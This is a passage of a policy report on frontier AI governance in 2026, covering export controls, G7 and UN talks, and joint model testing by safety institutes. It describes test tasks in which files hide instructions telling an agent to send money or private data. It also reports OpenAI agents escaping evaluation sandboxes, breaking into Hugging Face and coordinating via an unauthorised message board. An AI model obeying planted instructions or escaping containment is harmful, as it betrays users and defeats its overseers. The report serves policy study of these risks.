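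The government could reply that a rival could copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on a huge number of the original's answers. The Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because people can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, and even so, the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts finished programs.

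On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence and whether he had followed the interagency process in the 2018 act (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce under secretary, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the order.

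These legal doubts were of little use to other countries, because the order took effect at once and only Anthropic, its customers and members of Congress could challenge it.

### Two lessons from the same 18 days

Supporters of a US-led coalition saw the episode as evidence that Washington can do what the adviser in Ottawa said Carney could not. With one letter, Washington made a leading model unavailable to users everywhere within hours.

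However, export law let Lutnick restrict only foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. The episode therefore shows that Washington can cut off other countries, but not that it can legally keep a dangerous model off the US market. Anthropic thinks the government should have that power, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the June order did not meet that standard.

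Carney instead said on 14 June, during a visit to Ireland, that the restrictions showed the danger of relying on a few American providers. He said that "nobody has done anything wrong" but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). In a Dublin speech he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

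As at Davos, Carney's concern was reducing dependence rather than setting guardrails, and the two goals can conflict. A government that wants unhindered access to powerful models will object when anyone withdraws one, even for safety reasons. A coalition for guardrails would sometimes need to withdraw models itself, and its members would have to accept losing models that their own hospitals and banks might rely on.

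### The lunch on 17 June

Lutnick and Amodei met again at Evian, at a working lunch on AI. President Trump attended with Lutnick and two other cabinet members, alongside the other G7 leaders and about a dozen technology executives. The executives included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the heads of Mistral and Cohere.

Amodei's and Hassabis's remarks are known only from anonymous accounts given to CNBC, the American business news channel, and relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Two people with knowledge of the talks said both men wanted a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. One of these sources said Amodei wanted cooperation on structured access to frontier models, and trade in chips and components that excluded China. He also reportedly wanted countries to work together against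 AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Anthropic declined to comment on the meeting.

Altman's proposal is better documented, because OpenAI described it in a briefing. He called for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give governments a place to cooperate. According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described it to reporters as a forum for democratic countries, with the United States leading the process. This is considerably narrower than Altman's description, which sounds more inclusive than a coalition built to exclude China.

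Lehane also said that creating standards would help ensure "continued access to the frontier models". This was a strong incentive for allies who had lost access to Fable the previous Friday to take part. Common standards would also benefit the companies by making it less likely that another government order would cut off their foreign customers. As reported, neither proposal specified what a developer would have to do before releasing a model, or who could block a release.

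CNBC also reported, citing two unnamed people, that Carney agreed the United States could lead such a coalition. BetaKit and The Next Web repeated the claim, but CNBC's report is the only original source for it. Carney's office did not immediately respond to CNBC. The official summary from the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) records a discussion of a "robust, coordinated approach" to the risks of AI and notes that Carney raised online safety, opportunities for workers and AI sovereignty. It does not mention American leadership. Lehane said on the record that leaders from other countries acknowledged the United States "certainly could play the lead role" on standards. His account makes CNBC's report more plausible, but he works for a company that wants the United States to lead.

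Even if the report is accurate, Carney conceded very little. Saying the United States could lead a coalition does not commit Canada to joining it, and his "variable geometry" lets a country belong to several groups at once. No account of the lunch has Carney suggesting a coalition without the United States, which matters more for the Ottawa proposal.

### What the G7 adopted

The leaders unanimously adopted nine statements at Evian, none of them about frontier AI. Two included related requests, but these placed no duty on developers. In their call on the safety of minors online, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the leaders supported impartial evaluations of AI models and common standards for assessing them, but only to judge the effect on minors. In the statement on economic growth, they asked a G7 group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate" in light of recent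 frontier models. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that they also assigned finance officials and regulators to study how such models might affect financial stability and jobs.

Access to American models was more urgent. The leaders discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners", either countries or companies, could use advanced American models for cyber defence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for Europeans to use the best models safely. She presented Europe as a leading market for industrial AI that complements American strength in frontier models, The National (2026) reported. The leaders explored common principles on access but did not agree on a joint declaration, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*.

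Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" in his letter nine days later, but the organisations that then regained access to Mythos were American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Allies had asked for access at Evian, but when the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the US government on extending Mythos to other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

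Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, announced the most ambitious plan at his closing press conference (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). He said that a number of democracies would build a platform over the coming months to set common standards for frontier models and share information on security. Ministers were to finalise the work in September, the same month Solomon reported his G7 talks about a board to evaluate models. Macron wanted to keep frontier models away from authoritarian governments and people who might misuse them, which fits easily with American export policy but does much less about a model that its own developer cannot control.

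The G7 made more progress on minerals. The leaders expanded the critical-minerals alliance that Canada had launched in 2025, and Macron counted 195 projects with €64 billion of joint investment.

### Pax Silica

A US-led group on AI already existed before Evian. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. Members sign a non-binding declaration. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, ten new members joined around its second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, bringing the total to 24:

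- **Europe:** the European Union, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands
- **Latin America:** Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama
- **Central Asia:** Kazakhstan

Japan and South Korea had joined earlier. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. The first project officials previewed there was a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports. Pax Silica deals with the materials and machines behind AI, and Tanner and colleagues describe nothing in it that would require anyone to test a model.

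Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains why allies still find the US-led coalition useful. The coalition offers some protection against Chinese pressure on supplies and helps countries cooperate on chips, minerals and energy. Japan, South Korea and Europe also make equipment and materials that the American industry needs, and they need American processors, models and cloud services. Brookings adds that joining a group organised by Washington remains the default for middle powers because they have not built one of their own. France at first opposed the EU's joining the coalition, and the EU joined only in late June, about two weeks after Europeans lost access to Fable.

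Pax Silica membership may come with conditions. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partners that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which launched in July with 29 founding members, including Kazakhstan, which had also signed the Pax Silica declaration. Quartz (2026) reported that China's foreign minister had promoted the Chinese alternative during the G7 summit, calling on the day of the lunch for an AI organisation open to all countries.

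However, the draft does not name China, and Brookings notes that its wording is broad enough to cover a group of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the draft. If it did, Germany would have a problem, because it belongs to Pax Silica and is also Canada's anchor partner in the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which is meant to reduce dependence on American suppliers.

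### Would Washington write the rules?

The best argument for a US-led coalition is that it would include the country where most frontier developers are based. If the American government required a developer to fix a dangerous model before release, people in every country would benefit. A middle-power coalition could set conditions only for its own markets, and a developer might leave those markets instead of complying. Anthropic's response to the June order suggests that companies comply quickly when the American government insists.

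The current administration has shown little interest in a general requirement of this kind. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that it does not directly mention testing and gives NIST only a consultative role. However, NIST's testing centre has separate evaluation agreements with five developers. At a UN meeting on AI governance in July, the American representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

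The order against Anthropic shows that the administration will nonetheless restrict a model when it sees a threat to national security. Mayer Brown thinks the fear of foreign military use had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. A US-led coalition might therefore agree fairly easily on keeping cyber capabilities from China and Russia. Rules to prevent loss of control of AI would be harder to agree on, because they would restrict American companies even when no foreign adversary was involved.

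The June order is also better evidence about American reliability than the second-hand story from California that the policy advocate told in Ottawa. Officials gave Anthropic no detailed reasons in writing and, by Kessler's account, held no interagency review. This looks more like haste than bad faith, and they restored access in less than three weeks. But an ally that depends on the models could lose access either way. A coalition could reduce the risk by requiring Washington to consult members before cutting them off, but none of the proposals reported from Evian included this requirement.

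A separate coalition would still be exposed to US retaliation. Brookings says Washington might respond with licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, or pressure through security relationships. Europe, Japan and South Korea have some leverage because American companies need their chipmaking machines, materials and memory chips. Brookings does not name Canada among these suppliers. It advises against threatening to withhold supplies, because that would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid.

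## Joint testing by safety institutes

At Evian, Sam Altman asked for an international forum that would set common standards for testing AI. Governments had already been working on such standards together since November 2024, in a group that includes Canada, several of its closest allies and the United States. Its members have jointly tested AI models three times. This work is the most practical cooperation on AI safety that middle powers have so far, but it does not require companies to do anything.

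### From the Seoul statement to the Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which ten countries and the European Union adopted on 21 May 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Safety institutes and similar government offices formed the Network six months later. The EU is a member, but Germany and Italy are not members in their own right. Kenya joined without having signed the Seoul statement. China is not a member.

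In December 2025, the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United States had already dropped "safety" from its own institute's name, so the change probably also made it easier for the country to stay in the network.

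NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the United States' aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence, and adds that the American centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". The centre hosted the San Diego meeting but did not take part in the most recent joint test. The Ottawa speakers wanted an authority separate from both superpowers, so they could not simply turn the Network into one while the United States remained a member.

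### A joint test of AI agents

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) identifies three published joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test of chatbots in ten languages in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test of agents, the largest of the three, which nine members carried out. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cyberattacks.

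For fraud and leaks, the institutes went through five steps:

1. They took tasks from public benchmarks and rewrote questions as orders, so that "how can I do this" became "do this for me". Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.
2. They wrote simulated tools for the agents to use, so that nothing an agent did could affect real accounts or people.
3. They translated 156 tasks and 132 tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.
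4. Singapore ran two unnamed models on the tasks in every language and recorded what the agents did at each stage.
5. Staff at the institutes read these records and graded each one as a pass or a fail. Two other AI models graded the same records, so that the institutes could compare them with the human graders.

In some tasks, the user asked outright for something harmful, such as retrieving another person's chat history. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. In a few, the user was careless and might, for example, ask the agent to post some tweets from a file without noticing that one contained a password.

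The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, ranging from about 33 to 57 per cent across languages. The smaller one averaged 23 per cent. These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use the tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks.

A good score could also mislead. On leaks of sensitive information, the smaller model did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which handled Farsi, concluded that the model was no more careful in that language. It was probably worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and it often failed to operate the tools. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

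The AI graders disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the AI graders classified the request as harmless. This is a problem for any government that wants to test many models quickly, because human grading is slow.

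In the cyber part, the United Kingdom, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two openly available models 119 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. They changed one setting at a time to see how it affected the results. Doubling the amount of text a model could process before it had to stop made almost no difference. Raising the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, made one model worse, although the published findings contradict each other about which one. Faults in the test itself were a bigger concern. A search for error messages found signs of technical faults in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. One set of instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

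Seah and colleagues recommend that testers try out the settings on a few tasks first, check that an agent can complete every task, and agree in advance how to grade ambiguous cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The scores are less reliable than these lessons because Singapore ran each model only once in each language, and with 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

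### Canada's part in the tests

Canada translated and graded the Farsi tasks and helped analyse the cyber results. It had done similar work in Cantonese and Farsi for the earlier exercise on chatbots, in which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The Canadian graders found that one prompt about copyright did not work under Canadian law, because T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Countries that want common tests will have to deal with many such differences over what counts as harm.

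However, Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada ran a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya was the only other member with no such record. Australia ran tests in both later exercises, before it had a safety institute. It relied on research groups listed by its Department of Industry, Science and Resources, including a unit of the national science agency and a university institute. The published records do not show whether Canada chose its role or lacked the means for a larger one. Either way, Canada would have a stronger case for leading a coalition on testing if it had run some of the tests.

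### The UK AI Security Institute and Claude Mythos

The United Kingdom and Singapore are the only members that led part of every exercise. The UK AI Security Institute also has regular access to the leading American models, which most of its partners lack. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The joint exercises, by contrast, relied mostly on models that anyone could download. The agreements make the UK institute the strongest of its kind outside the superpowers.

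Its best-known evaluation is of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said the model could discover new vulnerabilities in software, and had a commercial interest in being believed. The institute was in a good position to check the claim because it had early access to the model, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes in *That Mythos moment*, and had been tracking the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023.

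The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to break into a system to find hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of them. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed to complete a separate simulation of an attack on industrial equipment.

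The institute's simulated networks had no defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

Even these results were soon out of date. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

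The evaluation gave governments an independent check on a company's claim within weeks, and no other middle power has published anything comparable on Mythos. But Anthropic alone decided who could use the model, and the institute could only give advice. It told organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs.

### Kendall's offer to other middle powers

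Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, used the Mythos evaluation to argue for cooperation seven weeks before the Ottawa meeting. In her 28 April speech, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), she said that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. She wanted Britain to gain leverage by working more closely with "other so-called middle power nations", including on standards for deploying AI. Reuters reported that she had France, Germany and Canada in mind.

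She proposed that countries invest together in parts of the AI industry where they share an advantage, and that they combine their efforts on resilience, including AI security. As part of the resilience work, she promised that the Network would publish in July best practice on evaluating models, which it did. She also said that none of this should weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

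Kendall rejected calls to pause AI development. She said a pause would be a "double betrayal" of British talent and British interests, because other countries would go on exploiting the technology to their advantage and Britain's disadvantage. This is a reasonable objection to Britain stopping alone, but a much weaker one to a pause agreed by the leading countries, because nobody would then be left to exploit Britain's absence. Kendall did not discuss a joint pause. In her speech, she offered other middle powers better knowledge of what AI models can do and some shared investment, but no plan to restrain the companies that build them.

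### What Canada has agreed with Britain and Australia

Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work in three areas:

- **Standards:** they will collaborate on security standards that work in both countries and identify priorities for international ones.
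- **Information:** they will share more about AI security, and will send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.
- **Technical work:** their experts will regularly exchange what they know about frontier models, new risks and methods of evaluation.

The regular exchanges are the firmest of these promises. The two governments are only "exploring" whether to lend each other staff and coordinate their evaluations. Coordinated evaluations would help Canada most, since they could give its institute experience testing frontier models. The announcement mentions no budget or deadline. The two countries chose the Five Eyes for their most sensitive reports. American agencies could therefore read them, so this part of the partnership is not independent of Washington.

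The memorandum between Australia and Canada is similar but more modest. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes it as a framework for exchanging information, doing joint research on reducing the risks of advanced AI, and supporting recognised evaluation guidelines. The two governments announced it during a visit by Carney, before Australia had set up the institute meant to carry out its side of the agreement. They had already jointly led a research agenda in the Network on the risks of AI-generated content.

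The Alignment Project, a British-led research programme that the Canadian AI Safety Institute joined in 2025, is the only one of the three arrangements to which Canada has pledged a specific sum. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports that Canada promised C$1 million, paid through CIFAR, out of a total of C$29 million. The other funders include Amazon's cloud business and a Californian venture capital firm, and Bengio sits on the advisory board. Canada is therefore paying about 3 per cent of the cost of research that anyone may benefit from. The research could make future models safer, but funding it gives Canada no say over how companies build or release them.

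All three arrangements commit governments to talk, study or pay. None would require a developer to hand over a model for testing.

### Testing by consent

Developers decide who may test their closed models, and how. An institute that depends on their goodwill has a reason to avoid upsetting them, even if nobody threatens it. The United States has not solved this problem either, since the scheme the White House settled on in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of American models is voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

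In September the heads of several frontier developers called for outside organisations to place evaluators inside their companies. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, that no frontier company own them, and that their pay never depend on what they find. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns that access alone does not guarantee useful results. But the Forum's conditions are requests, and a company that agreed to them could later stop following them.

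Foreign institutes may need Washington's consent as well. On its face, the June order against Anthropic applied even to the British government's own testers.

The other weakness, which Schwab and colleagues identified, comes after the test. If the UK AI Security Institute decided that a model was too dangerous to release, it could only tell the developer, its own ministers and perhaps the public, and hope that one of them acted.

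### Should measurement come before rules?

Supporters of the Network reasonably reply that a government cannot enforce a limit on what models may do until testers agree on how to measure it. The Network's pilot showed how far they were from agreeing. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on the same set of school maths problems. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the model scored 96.4 per cent in the American test, 94.8 in the British one and 89.9 in Singapore's. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer in different ways. Once they had fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

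Suppose the test had measured a dangerous skill, and a treaty had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 92. The same model would have needed safeguards in London but not in Singapore. Its developer could have challenged the British result in court or had the model tested in Singapore.

Two teams can get different scores even when neither has made a mistake. On a reading test, the American team scored 82.7 and the British team 73.3, mainly because the Americans had spent more time working out which instructions got the best performance from the model. A regulator worried about misuse would want the higher figure, because a determined attacker would make the same effort. The Network's first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises testers always to grade answers in the same way, but to adapt their instructions to each model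 when they want to know the most it can do.

This work is going too slowly. The guide covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. Rules on biological weapons or loss of control would depend on these missing tests. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But Adan and colleagues, who looked for joint exercises published up to October 2026, found none after July 2025. In February 2026 the UK institute estimated that the hacking abilities of AI were doubling every 4.7 months, as reported in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At that rate, they would have doubled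 about three times between July 2025 and October 2026.

The argument for measuring first also applies only to some rules, such as a ban on models above a certain score, which needs an agreed way to calculate the score. Even without that agreement, middle powers could now pass a law that makes developers give government testers access, or wait for the tests to finish before they release a model. Such a law would also help their institutes with the measuring.

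## The Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier AI, September 2026

In the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the Call for Control) of 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Neither the United States nor China signed it, so it is the closest thing so far to the coalition that speakers in Ottawa wanted. Canada joined early, but Norway and Finland started it.

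### How the text came about

The Call for Control followed two weeks of warnings from inside the AI industry. In early September Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that he thought it more than 10 per cent likely that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Over 1,000 AI workers in the United States signed an appeal to slow development, and Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk also gave warnings. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products, the authorities would have stepped in. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he was already talking to colleagues abroad about a political response and planned to raise the subject at the UN General Assembly the following week.

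Støre texted one of those colleagues, Carney, to ask him to join and, by Støre's account, had an answer within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports this exchange, and also that Carney was discussing AI regulation with Emmanuel Macron at around the same time on Saint Pierre and Miquelon, a French archipelago off Newfoundland. By the Monday, Støre and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, had published a two-page text.

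Canada was willing, and Støre evidently wanted its name. But Canada said yes in ten minutes, so it probably had not negotiated the wording. The idea in the text that sounds most Canadian is an international institution for AI, which resembles the "technology stability" body that Carney had proposed earlier in the month. In June, Altman and Macron had also proposed bodies to set common standards, so the idea was not Canada's alone.

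### Mandatory testing

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has three numbered demands. In the first, the leaders call for companies to adopt "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They also want qualified evaluators to get enough access to assess the risks.

The leaders' request to companies for "mandatory" testing is odd, because a company can promise to test its models but only a legislature or regulator can require it to. The leaders did not promise to pass such laws. The signatories have almost no frontier developers of their own, so they could impose testing only on models offered in their markets. Carney's position is particularly awkward, because neither of the two AI-related bills his government introduced in June would require frontier developers to do any testing.

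The leaders also did not say which models count as frontier models, who decides whether an evaluator is qualified, or how much access is enough. Above all, they did not say what should happen when a model fails. A developer could test a model, let outsiders confirm that it was dangerous, publish the results and release the model the next day, and still have done what the leaders asked.

Testing before release would also have done little about the incidents that alarmed the leaders. In the preamble, they refer to AI systems that got around testing safeguards and accessed real-world systems without permission. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs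 on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI was already testing before release, and the damage began during that testing. Preventing a repeat would take rules on how companies contain the models they are testing, which the leaders did not ask for.

### Shared standards and incident reports

The second demand is the only one the signatories could carry out without anyone else's permission. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which would matter most to countries like Kenya that have little testing capacity.

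The leaders did not define a serious incident, say who would receive reports of one, or set a deadline for sending them. They pledged no money for the expertise that poorer countries are supposed to get. They also did not ask for a law requiring companies to report incidents to governments, and without one, governments may not learn of the incidents they are supposed to share.

The last omission matters a great deal. According to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), OpenAI confirmed in late September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. The Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June. OpenAI took months to confirm publicly that its agents had accessed the American government's websites, so Iceland or Moldova can hardly expect to hear sooner.

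### An institution for the United Nations to explore

The third demand is the most ambitious but has the weakest wording. The leaders asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross certain capability thresholds. Every UN member, including the United States and China, would have to take part in exploring this.

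The institution the leaders called for could convene states to discuss a dangerous model, but they did not suggest that it could stop anyone from training or releasing one, or indicate what the states should do once they had met. They did not name a threshold or decide who would measure it. Agreeing on how to measure it could take years, judging by how much the safety institutes' scores differed in their 2024 pilot. The leaders also did not specify what inspectors would check as part of "verification", and designs for a binding treaty differ greatly on this point.

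This demand also differs from the proposal made in Ottawa, where speakers wanted an authority separate from both superpowers. Støre and Stubb gathered a group without the superpowers, but used it to call for an institution that both could join. That choice makes sense because an institution without the United States and China would have very few frontier developers to supervise. However, either country can weaken the institution by staying out.

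The leaders set no deadline, budget or date for another meeting. On the day of the launch, a presenter at the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, what an appeal changes. He more or less conceded the point, saying that governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they have when frontier research is concentrated in a few companies in a few countries (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

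They also report that the chiefs of several of the largest AI companies had recently called for slower development. Støre and his co-signatories did not call for a slowdown. Støre said the most advanced models must develop at a pace that keeps people in control, but they did not specify one.

### Who signed and who did not

The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The countries were:

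- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Middle East and Central Asia:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Canada and Singapore

Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. The leaders left the text open for others to endorse, but the version on the Finnish president's website, last changed on the day of the launch, lists only the original names. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the number of countries at 21. Probably no other country had joined, because counting Finland's two signatures separately gives the same figure.

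About a third of the countries that signed the call are in Africa, Asia or the Middle East, so Zeff and colleagues' description of its leaders as a club of Western presidents and prime ministers fits the group's origins better than its membership. Kazakhstan is the most curious signatory because it already belonged to both the American-led Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Its government evidently saw no conflict in signing a third text. Kazakhstan's support suggests that the statement has broad appeal, but also that it probably requires very little of the governments that sign it.

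Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as countries that did not sign. South Korea and Brazil did not sign either. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries that signed, and Canada was the only signatory in the Americas. Sweden was the only Nordic country that did not sign.

The most likely explanation for Britain and France is that they had plans of their own. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20. France was organising a meeting of the UN Security Council, and Macron had announced a platform for common standards at Evian. Both countries were open to international rules, but each wanted to bring governments together itself. Canada also hopes to lead a coalition, so it faces competition from both.

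The reasons Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil stayed out are less clear. Their absence weakens the group because American AI companies need Japanese materials and South Korean memory chips, South Korea has one of the first binding laws on advanced AI, and India and Brazil have very large numbers of potential users. Without Britain, the group also lacks the best safety institute outside the superpowers, although five of the Network's ten members signed: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore.

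Most of the remaining bargaining power is European. The Commission oversees access to a large market and has an AI law to enforce, and the Netherlands makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. But only eight of the EU's 27 member states signed alongside von der Leyen. The signatories made a request without offering to use any of this power, for example by threatening to keep untested models out of their markets.

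### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. France argued that AI falls within the Council's work on peace and security because it makes expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain for people who want to do harm. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

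Bengio addressed the Council as co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is separate from the Safety Report he chairs. The panel assesses evidence for governments and has no power over companies. Two days earlier it had warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", as Aguirre noted in *Statement* (2026). It had also published an account of the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, so diplomats did not have to rely only on OpenAI's version. Bengio acknowledged the common suspicion that companies exaggerate the dangers as a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour.

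He rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He called for licensing of frontier AI, which goes further than anything in the Call for Control, because a regulator can refuse a licence. He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. The definition would fill one of the gaps Støre and Stubb left.

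Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. According to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, he asked for common standards to measure capabilities and risks, and for fast, accurate reporting of incidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could warn each other about new vulnerabilities.

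Amodei had three proposals:

1. narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
2. evaluation and verification systems, so that states could assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their commitments
3. common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying others of incidents that affect global security

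Both men asked for much of what the 22 leaders had asked for on the Monday. This makes it harder for other companies to call common tests or incident reports unworkable. But a standard is easy to support before anyone has written it or attached a penalty. Neither proposal, as Xinhua reported it, would give a government the power to stop a release.

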